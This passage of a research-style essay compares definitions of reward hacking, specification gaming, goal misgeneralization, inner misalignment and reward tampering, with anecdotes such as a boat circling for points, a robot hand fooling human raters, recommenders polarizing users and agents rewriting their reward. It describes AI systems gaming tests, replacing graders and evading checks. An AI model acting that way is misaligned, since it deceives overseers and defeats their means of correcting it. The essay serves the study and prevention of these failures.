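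This gave them two alignment problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer gap is so named because it lies between the system and the people outside it, and the inner gap because it lies entirely within the machine learning system. Hubinger and colleagues described the inner gap as one kind of reward-result gap.

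Their example, similar to Turner's later one, is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later passes blue doors to reach other red objects, it is still skilled but is pursuing the wrong target. In their words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". This is the idea later called goal misgeneralization, but here it concerned mesa-optimizers, and whether a system is one depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

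Langosco and colleagues dropped the requirement of internal search. An early version of their paper used "objective robustness failure", a phrase Hubinger had used in 2020 for cases where an agent loses the goal but keeps the skill. They switched to Rohin Shah's proposed term, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and partly so that the field would not have two terms for one phenomenon. They defined it as an agent getting low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

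Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which is easy to misread because Hubinger and colleagues use "intended goal" for what the programmers want. The training reward matches what the programmers want only if it is well specified, which is a premise of goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues widened the definition of goal misgeneralization to any learning system, including language models trained without reinforcement learning. They also tightened it by requiring that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise the failure is one of capability. By the time they paired goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment, the meaning of "inner" had broadened. The model that learned to sort by absolute value is inner-misaligned in this later sense, but in Hubinger and colleagues' sense it is inner-misaligned only if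 it works by searching for answers that satisfy an internal objective, which a sorting rule hardly requires.

### The definitions compared

| Author | Year | Term | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIXIjs* | 2017 | Wireheading | Taking direct control of the reward signal or sensors | High reward earned through the original signal |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Reward hacking | Loopholes in the objective or its implementation; wireheading | Side effects; failures from distribution shift |
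| Everitt and colleagues | 2017 | Reward corruption | Misspecified rewards, sensor errors, wireheading, misread feedback | Cases where observed and true reward agree |
| Leike and colleagues | 2017 | Reward gaming | Introducing or exploiting errors in the reward function | Side effects; distribution shift |
| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | Reward hacking | Reward gaming and reward tampering | The reward-result gap |
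| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | Reward gaming | Exploiting a misspecified reward function | Tampering |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | Inner misalignment | A gap between the base objective and a mesa-objective | Systems that do no internal search; flaws in the base objective |
| DeepMind | 2020 | Specification gaming | Reward loopholes, simulator bugs, tampering | Flaws in the learning algorithm |
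| Everitt and colleagues | 2021 | Reward tampering | Improper influence on the reward function, its feedback or its inputs | Gaming |
| Skalse and colleagues | 2022 | Reward hacking | Harm to the true reward from optimizing a proxy, including by tampering | Proxies whose improvement can never lower the true reward |
| Langosco and colleagues | 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | Capable pursuit of another goal, with low reward, in a new environment | Incapable behaviour; unintended behaviour that scores highly |
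| Shah and colleagues | 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | The same in any learning system, with or without internal search | Incorrect feedback; loss of the ability to do the intended task |

### Disagreements about words and about the problem

Much of the conflict in the table is over wording. DeepMind's post counts tampering as specification gaming, while Everitt and colleagues in 2021 say that tampering excludes gaming, and both statements can be true. An agent can get unintended reward by exploiting the reward process as it stands or by interfering with it. DeepMind uses "gaming" for both, while Leike and colleagues in 2018, and Everitt and colleagues after them, use it only for the first. Victoria Krakovna worked on the corruption paper, the DeepMind post and the tampering paper, so the change of vocabulary is poor evidence of a change of view. If a model replaced its grader, these researchers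 would agree on what it did, but Amodei and colleagues would call it reward hacking, DeepMind would call it specification gaming, and Everitt and colleagues would call it reward tampering.

The two parts may not really differ. Skalse and colleagues call the 2018 distinction "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering, provided that the description of the world's state records the effects. Tampering would then be one more behaviour that a badly written function fails to punish. In the sorting task, for example, the designers could add a rule that gives 0 whenever the grading script has changed.

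Amodei and colleagues had already replied that some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function, so no implementation of it can be perfectly faithful. The rule against changed scripts works only while it runs somewhere the model can't alter. If the model can replace that check too, it never receives the 0. Skalse and colleagues seem right about reward functions on paper, but in a running system it still matters what the agent can alter, even if the reward function is perfect. Everitt and colleagues (2021) concede part of the point. The standard formal model of an environment doesn't identify any part of the world as the reward function, so someone has to specify that part before tampering can be defined.

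The dispute over inner alignment is also partly about facts. If trained systems rarely search internally, inner misalignment as Hubinger and colleagues defined it will be rare, but goal misgeneralization could still be common. Langosco and colleagues, unlike Shah and colleagues, consider mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization distinct, because a mesa-optimizer could have the correct objective and still pursue it by undesirable means, as when a prediction system makes its own predictions come true. This disagreement is again partly about definitions, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization may be equivalent if "mesa-optimization" is read broadly enough.

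Tampering is hard to classify as outer or inner misalignment for a different reason. Everitt and colleagues regard their 2021 work as solely about outer alignment. They analyse an agent that maximizes the reward it observes, and tampering can be the best policy for such an agent even if it made no error in what it learned. The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead considers policies shaped by training, and predicts tampering mainly from those that already have bad goals. Which analysis applies to a real system depends on whether training produces agents that pursue reward, which Turner and Gwern disagreed about.

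## When is an unexpected solution an exploit and not a creative success?

Calling a behaviour specification gaming is a judgement about what the designers wanted. Training algorithms don't make this distinction. A policy-gradient update, for example, includes the reward but not the designers' intentions, so it reinforces a creative solution and an exploit equally if they score equally well. DeepMind attributes both to the same ingenuity in the search for solutions. Whether the result is welcome depends on how well the objective matches what the designers wanted.

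### Three surprising solutions

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalled that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Silver describes the training as a long series of small discoveries, in which the system tries variations and keeps whatever works. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study.

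The robot arm that flipped the red Lego block instead of stacking it also found an easy route to reward, because its fixed bonus required only that the block's bottom face be at a height of more than 3 cm. DeepMind says a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

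The boat that circled for points instead of racing was playing a game called CoastRunners. It found a lagoon where it could repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind attributes this behavior to the points, which acted as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate progress that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each situation has a fixed value and the agent earns the difference when it moves from one to another. Ignoring discounting, going from a situation worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2 and going back loses 2, so a full circle earns nothing. Points for targets that keep reappearing do not cancel in this way. According to an account that Dharna and colleagues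 quote, the researchers had assumed that the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

All three systems found an unfamiliar way to score well. AlphaGo's objective was to win, which was also what its designers wanted, so they lost nothing when it abandoned human convention. Move 37 would have been an error if they had wanted a program that plays like a human master. The arm's bonus for a raised block and the boat's points for targets were proxies, and both systems reached situations where a high score no longer meant doing the real task well.

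Better search produces more exploits as well as more creative successes. DeepMind argues that when a specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm finds something closer to it. Dharna and colleagues report a likely example from the dungeon game NetHack, in which agents had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but a new agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. The researchers watched it play and saw that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the reward code counted this as success. The researchers suspected that their method reached rarer parts of the game because it explored more deeply than earlier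 methods.

### Is there an objective dividing line?

According to DeepMind, researchers who use Atari games to test a learning algorithm see specification gaming as a sign of a capable algorithm, because they want to know whether it can maximize a given objective, while people who want Lego blocks stacked see it as a failure, because they care about the outcome. DeepMind places desirable and undesirable surprises on a spectrum and says there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

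One anecdote that Dharna and colleagues collected tests this claim. Sumeet Batra and his co-workers trained a simulated humanoid with an algorithm that looks for many different ways of moving, classified by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Such simulations normally restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, because it has probably fallen. The researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that a foot-contact value of zero was unreachable, since a walker has to put its feet down. But the robot fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

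This motion was a discovery for researchers who collect gaits, who had expected that region to be empty. But it would be an exploit of a missing rule if a company wanted the robot to walk across a warehouse. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit, although Batra's team had removed the rule deliberately.

DeepMind's claim is right in that neither the motion nor its score is enough to tell us whether the solution is an exploit or a creative success. The image of a spectrum is less apt because it suggests that each solution has one position between creative and exploitative, while the hip-glide's position depends on the user. Once we know who the user is, the answer is fairly clear. Some solutions do belong in the middle, though, because they achieve what the user wanted but have a downside the user would not have accepted.

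### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues tried to make the line precise by comparing reward functions. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the first function is the proxy and the second the true reward, then switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each room.

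| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No two plans come out in opposite orders |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but loses on the true reward (1 to 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | No two plans come out in opposite orders |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but lose on the true reward (2.5 to 3) |

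Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy as long as together they don't outweigh any detail that remains.

Even a safe pair can become hackable if the robot may use more policies. In the first row, suppose that the robot may also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score does not help. For a finite set of policies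 that differ in behaviour, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and is not constant.

To apply the definition, the designer must choose a set of policies and supply the true reward for each one, which is hard to write down. The definition then determines whether a pair of reward functions is hackable, not whether a particular behaviour is an exploit. Almost every realistic proxy is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while it learns to wash dishes. Such a policy makes the pair hackable, but rewarding an agent for clean dishes is very unlikely to produce it.

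### Worse than a reference policy

To judge whether an actual policy is an exploit, one needs something to compare it with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a "base policy", such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their definition has two parts. First, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes absurd proxies. Maximizing the negative of the true reward would also make things worse, but nobody would call that reward hacking, since it was never a reasonable proxy. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy:

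J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The Lego task gives a small example if we treat each attempt as a single step. Suppose a human demonstrator makes ten attempts, stacking the block in eight and dropping it immediately in the other two. The proxy reward is 1 if the attempt earns the height bonus, and the true reward is 1 if the block ends up stacked; otherwise each is 0. The two rewards agree on all ten attempts, so their correlation is r = 1, and the demonstrator's average true reward is 0.8. The trained arm flips the block every time, which earns a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. This is reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense because the arm's true reward is lower than the demonstrator's average.

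They tested the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. The figures are medians over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Proxy | True reward of the base policy | True reward after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
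| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed instead of total commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic control | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Gives priority to cheaper insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model instead of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Extra reward for standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

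In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the motorway and raised the average speed, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This convincingly matches what most people would call an exploit. But earlier researchers had already presented the first three settings as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases but leave open whether it can decide doubtful ones. The chatbot setting also shows how hard it is to find a true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used the larger reward model as the true reward, but found that with enough optimization a policy could hack that model too.

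Their definition requires the designer to choose a base policy as well as the true reward, and the choice of base policy can change whether a system counts as reward hacking. If the base policy for the Lego task is an untrained arm that never stacks anything, its true reward never varies, so there is no correlation to calculate and the definition doesn't apply. Suppose instead that the base policy stacks the block in one attempt out of ten, while the trained arm stacks it in two and flips it in eight. The trained arm has not hacked its reward under the definition, because it stacks more often than the base policy, even though most of its bonuses come from flipping. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at the base policy because a designer whose system falls below it might have done better to keep the base policy. That is a sensible test of whether optimization did harm, but it doesn't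 separate the exploits in a policy's behaviour from the legitimate successes.

Laidlaw and colleagues also criticize the earlier definition for accepting only proxies that are essentially rescaled copies of the true reward. This criticism is fair when policies can randomize freely, but they leave out the result for finite sets of policies.

People hardly ever play moves like Move 37 or block on-ramps, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to identify an exploit. This matters because Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing a policy for departing from the situations and actions of the base policy. They make the penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), so it is stronger when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward under the base policy. In Go, with human play as the base, this penalty could have discouraged Move 37. AlphaGo didn't need it because winning was still the right measure in positions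 that no human would have reached. A correlation under the base policy can't establish that a proxy will remain accurate in unfamiliar situations. In the Lego example, the correlation was perfect only because the demonstrator never flipped a block. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within what the base policy does at least occasionally.

### Flawed rewards and loose environments

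Dharna and colleagues collected stories that researchers mostly tell one another informally, extending the earlier collection on digital evolution to machine learning in general. They circulated a call through their networks and social media for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and approached some researchers directly. The collection, published in August 2026, contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They count sixteen as new, told by the scientists themselves, and took the rest from papers, interviews and posts, in some cases after checking details with the people involved. Because the call sought surprising cases, the collection is good evidence of how varied these failures are and how they work, but not of how often they happen. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace.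 Krakovna is a co-author, so the collection's agreement with DeepMind's post is not independent support.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking, which they treat as a synonym for specification gaming, into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment permits behavior the designers never meant to allow. Two examples from a benchmark based on the combat game StarCraft II illustrate these categories. In the first example, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. In the second, researchers trained agents without these intermediate rewards, and scores rose as hoped. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, after which the game's built-in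 AI took over their units and fought competently.

The researchers fixed the second problem by changing what happens at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the story would have counted as a case of flawed rewards. The category therefore depends partly on which fix someone chooses. Dharna and colleagues admit that the line between the categories is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environments specify a task together. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat would probably not have gone round in circles if the points had been the same but there had been no lagoon.

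Behavior in simulated hide-and-seek is just as hard to classify. In an early version the arena had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving, which makes this a failure of both the environment and the reward. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf over to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them out through the wall. The researchers wanted inventive strategies of the kind a person might try, so these were exploits. To someone testing the physics software, they would have been useful bug reports.

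The split makes no difference to the three scores in the sorting task, because farming shields and handing over control both have a low intended reward, a high reward as written and a high recorded reward. Dharna and colleagues' categories help show where a fix is needed, but someone still has to decide what the designers intended.

### Unstated, revised and conflicting intentions

Designers leave much of what they want unsaid. Dharna and colleagues retell how researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma. The reactor's physicists doubted this could work, and were in awe when the controller held the plasma stable for two seconds. But it had used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because it might eventually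 break the reactor. The researchers took those coils away from the controller, retrained it and got stable plasma without the strain.

Nobody had written down that the controller should spare the machine, but the physicists would have said so if asked. A reasonable test for unstated intent is whether the designers would have ruled out the behaviour had they heard it described beforehand. The coil strategy was unwanted by this test, but it is less clear that it was specification gaming, because the controller did achieve the intended outcome of stable plasma. Amodei and colleagues, who kept harmful side effects separate from reward hacking, might well have classed the strain on the machine as a side effect.

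A solution can contradict its designer's expectations without contradicting their intentions, though. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments in search of complex entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement, and assumed that 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the limit. The program found ten. Like the surfing seekers, it had broken an assumption about what was possible. After days of discussion with his adviser, Krenn realized that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. The experiment left open which crystal had produced the photons, and this uncertainty could carry entanglement. Krenn had believed that ten dimensions were impossible, but he had never wanted to exclude them. If the result had come from a bug in his simulator instead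 of real physics, the same output would have been an exploit.

It is harder to judge a behaviour when people change their minds after seeing it. Go players changed their view of a fifth-line move, but they had always wanted to win and had only learned something about how to do it. Suppose instead that a customer asks for a robot that moves forward fast, sees the hip-glide and objects that the robot should use its feet. If the customer always wanted walking and forgot to mention it, the robot exploited an omission. If the wish is new, the robot did what the customer wanted at the time, and it seems fairer to treat the wish as a new specification than to call the old behaviour an exploit in hindsight. It may be impossible to tell which happened unless the customer wrote down the purpose as well as the measure before training began.

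Designers and users can also want different things. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the tokamak project, found it "really cool" that reinforcement learning exploits whatever earns reward. His team wanted to know whether a neural network could control plasma at all, and the first controller showed that it could. The physicists also had to protect the reactor. Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both assume a single true reward, but here there were arguably two. The same controller could be a success under one and reward hacking under the other, and neither definition of reward hacking specifies whose reward should count. With a language model, the user's prompt adds another statement of intent.

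## When does gaming a reward become tampering with it?

Designers have goals for a system, but they also make many assumptions about the process that rewards it. They expect the grading script to run as they wrote it, the sensors to keep working, and the people who give feedback to report what they really think. Everitt and colleagues (2021) based their criterion for tampering on such assumptions. Designers hope that the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually, as long as certain conditions hold. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making some of those conditions fail.

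If the conditions all hold and the reward still favours the wrong behaviour, an agent that exploits the reward is gaming it. A model that hard-codes ten sorted lists is gaming, because it leaves the script, the lists and the stored answers alone. A model that replaces the script is tampering, because it breaks a condition its designers were relying on. The criterion applies whether or not the agent intends to cheat, but somebody has to state what the conditions were, and Everitt and colleagues accept that designers may leave them implicit.

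### Rewriting the reward function

Their running example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds. At each step the agent receives

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are each either +1 or −1. Two tiles on the grid hold these values, and an agent that steps on one of them flips its value. The values are wrong at the start, so rocks earn reward and diamonds cost it. A user occupies another tile and corrects both values when the agent visits. The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and stays off the two tiles.

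| Values in force | One diamond in the goal area | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: d = −1, r = +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user: d = +1, r = −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After avoiding the user and flipping d: d = +1, r = +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will make the values of rocks and diamonds both positive and gather both. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. Besides wireheading, it includes feedback tampering, which means interfering with how people train or correct the reward function.

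Comparing the intended, written and recorded rewards worked for the sorting task, but it can miss feedback tampering. Suppose the agent walks around the user, leaves both tiles alone and gathers rocks. The intended reward is low, but the written function rewards rocks, and the recorded reward matches it. Hard-coding produces the same pattern, so the failure looks like a faulty objective. The objective was faulty, but the designers had arranged for a correction and the agent prevented it. To detect the tampering, an investigator would have to know which corrections should have happened.

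### Distorting the inputs

A reward function works from observations, such as a camera image or a GPS reading. Designers rely on some relationship between these observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. They allow this relationship to vary somewhat, since a robot that turns its head will get a different image. An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a self-driving car stops driving after it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, while the function that rewards arrival remains intact.

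A second version of the grid shows how this could increase an agent's reward. The agent can now see only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to one part of the view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The grid has only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by visiting the special tile until all four parts of its view contain fake diamonds, and then going to the goal area.

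The boundary between gaming and input tampering is less firm than it first appears. Everitt and colleagues write in their introduction that tampering excludes gaming, but later they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". Both descriptions make sense, since the agent broke a condition, but the reward function also ran as written and gave reward for something worthless.

A better reward function could in principle have withheld the reward. With access to the agent's full history of actions and observations, it could reward only an agent that took one step up, stepped right and stopped, which is the efficient way to deliver the real diamond. This improvement, like a rule against changed grading scripts, fails if the agent can replace the function. So input tampering overlaps with gaming, but function tampering is distinct from it.

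### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study whether an agent would benefit from tampering, which is a separate question from whether it has tampered. These diagrams map what can affect what in a decision problem. Square nodes represent decisions, diamond nodes represent rewards the agent is trying to maximize, and round nodes represent anything else. Solid arrows mark possible causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision mark the information available to the agent when it decides.

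An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way, from a decision through the event to a reward. For the first grid, the analysis goes as follows:

1. Draw nodes for the agent's action, the resulting positions of the rocks and diamonds, the reward function then in force (the values d and r), and the reward.
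2. Draw an arrow from the action to the positions, because the agent can push things. Draw another from the action to the reward function, because the agent can step on the tiles or avoid the user.
3. Draw arrows from the positions and from the reward function to the reward, because both enter the formula.
4. Trace the paths. The designers want the agent to use action → positions → reward. But there is also action → reward function → reward, which is the route for tampering.

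On the second grid, the route for input tampering is action → camera lens → observation → reward. If the designers could make the lens impossible to alter, the arrow from action to lens would disappear, and so would the incentive to tamper with the input.

A path shows only that an agent could gain by tampering. If the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, the path would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that one exists. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching theorem for problems with a single decision. A diagram "admits" an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least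 one set of probabilities and rewards that fits the diagram, which need not be the set that applies in a real system.

The diagrams also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and they leave out any path the designer doesn't know about, such as a security hole that lets an agent reach its reward code. Even when an incentive is real, it describes what the best policies would do, and a trained system may not be capable of finding the path.

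### Corrupt rewards that the agent did not cause

The corrupt-reward model of Everitt and colleagues (2017) leaves out most of this causal structure. In it, a fixed function C turns each state's true reward into the observed one, and the agent chooses only which states to visit. The agent cannot change the reward function, so there is no causal path through it to trace. The model represents hijacking the reward channel as going to a state where the channel is hijacked.

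When the house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C returns 1 for that state, whatever the true reward. If a pipe burst above the robot in the kitchen and soaked the same sensor, the model could represent this in exactly the same way, though the robot did nothing to cause the fault. By the 2021 criterion, the burst pipe is not tampering, but entering the shower is tampering if the designers were counting on a dry sensor, even if the robot went in only to clean the tiles.

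| Event | Corrupt reward (2017) | Tampering (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for points instead of racing | Yes | No |
| A burst pipe short-circuits the sensor | Yes | No |
| The robot enters the shower and short-circuits the sensor | Yes | Yes, if a working sensor was a condition |
| An agent rewrites its reward function to get more reward | Yes | Yes |

The 2017 paper was about coping with corrupt rewards, whatever their cause. Its positive results assume that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. But a designer who wants to remove an incentive to tamper needs to know what the agent can influence, which the corrupt-reward model does not represent.

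*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) took a position between the two. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot alter. REALab, a simulated 3D world, instead stores the reward in the positions of two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. The agent's reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis. If the agent moves the second block, the error lasts only until the next reward is written, but moving the base block causes a permanent error because the program keeps placing the second block relative to the base's original position.

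Kumar and colleagues also assume that the feedback is accurate before it enters the blocks, which excludes gaming from the problem. They do not distinguish between deliberately pushing a block and accidentally bumping it. They acknowledge that tampering is hard to define precisely, even though people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

### Hard cases

Many difficult cases depend on where one thinks the reward process begins. In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts, and the hand learned to appear to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate human feedback and discuss tampering separately.

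If the reward process begins at the camera, the hand changed nothing in it, because the camera still recorded what was in front of it and people misjudged the picture. If the process begins at the object, the hand broke a link the designers relied on between looking grasped and being grasped. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an agent puts a picture in front of a camera. The picture doesn't change how the camera responds to the world as a whole, so they define input tampering by the features relevant to the task, which lets them count the picture as tampering. But the hand, unlike the picture, has to move around in front of the camera to do the task, so the post's classification seems better unless the designers had counted on a clear view. If the hand did tamper, it also tampered with the feedback, because the mistaken judgements were used to train the reward model.

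The word "fool" describes the effect on the evaluators. A hand that learned by trial and error could have arrived at this position without representing the evaluators. Neither classification depends on whether it represented them.

Recommender systems raise the same question about people's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Future clicks therefore depend on interests that the system can't observe. The articles it recommends can change those interests, which affects later clicks and so the system's reward.

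In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a standard algorithm that learns the long-term value of each action consistently used its early recommendations to polarize simulated users. Later recommendations that matched the users' changed views then succeeded more reliably. The simulation was much smaller than a real platform, so it is better evidence that this strategy is possible than of how common it is.

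This counts as tampering only if the reward process begins in the user's head, where Krakovna and colleagues place part of the specification. If the process begins at the click counter, the system gamed a poor proxy for useful content, since the counter correctly recorded real clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a separate term, "user tampering", and argue that existing remedies for reward tampering are not enough to address it.

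Even if preferences are part of the reward process, people's interests change all the time, so designers need a baseline for judging tampering. Kumar and colleagues discuss a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. They define the true reward by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. This definition works for addictive games but helps less with an article that changes a reader's mind by informing her, because designers must already know which influences count as manipulation.

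One might hope to settle such cases by asking what the recommender was trying to influence. Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives* offer a partial answer. Let U be the clicks and let O_d be the opinion a user would have after seeing post d. There is an incentive to control opinion if, under every optimal policy,

E[U with opinion set to O_d] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative post d, while the post actually shown stays the same. Suppose that a political post gets a click 60 percent of the time, partly because it agitates the user. If the user somehow stayed as calm as after an apolitical post, the figure would be 40 percent. The two differ, so the incentive exists.

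But suppose also that an apolitical post would get a click only 30 percent of the time. The recommender would then choose the political post even if that post had no effect on opinion. *Agent Incentives* mentions a narrower notion, intention, which covers only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. Opinion would not qualify in this example, although the user ends up just as agitated. The 2021 tampering criterion requires only an influence that breaks a condition, not an incentive or an intention. Tampering can therefore be accidental, and finding an incentive does not prove that tampering took place.

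Exploiting a bug is not necessarily tampering. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together exploited a bug, but this affected only how it moved. The Super Mario bug, which lets a player run arbitrary code by taking the right sequence of actions, looks easier to classify as tampering. But if the reward were for finishing a level and the agent ran code that moved Mario to the end, that would be the same kind of gaming as the robot's.

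If the agent instead writes a larger number into the score counter from which the training program takes its reward, it has altered the output of the reward process, which is function tampering. One could also treat the counter as part of the game and the program that reads it as the reward function, and then the agent has tampered with an input. The kind of tampering depends on where the reward function is taken to begin, but under either description the designers were relying on the counter to reflect play. An agent that found the sequence by pressing buttons at random would also have stopped the counter from reflecting play.

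### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a way to remove the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function without locking the code away. They call it current-reward-function optimization and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change any part of their own code. A standard agent planning at time k adds up the future rewards R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at a later time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), using the function in force now. Suppose the user has already corrected the grid, so that a diamond earns 1 and a rock earns −1. The agent could step on a tile to make rocks valuable later, but it gains nothing by doing so, because it evaluates that future with the present function, under which each rock still earns −1. The agent still has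 an incentive to distort its inputs, however. If it tapes fake diamonds to its lens, its future observations will contain more apparent diamonds, and the present function will score them highly, because the path action → lens → observation → reward remains.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this on a version of the grid where the agent can push the words that define the reward. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper, but an agent that used its current reward function did not. The second agent collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds.

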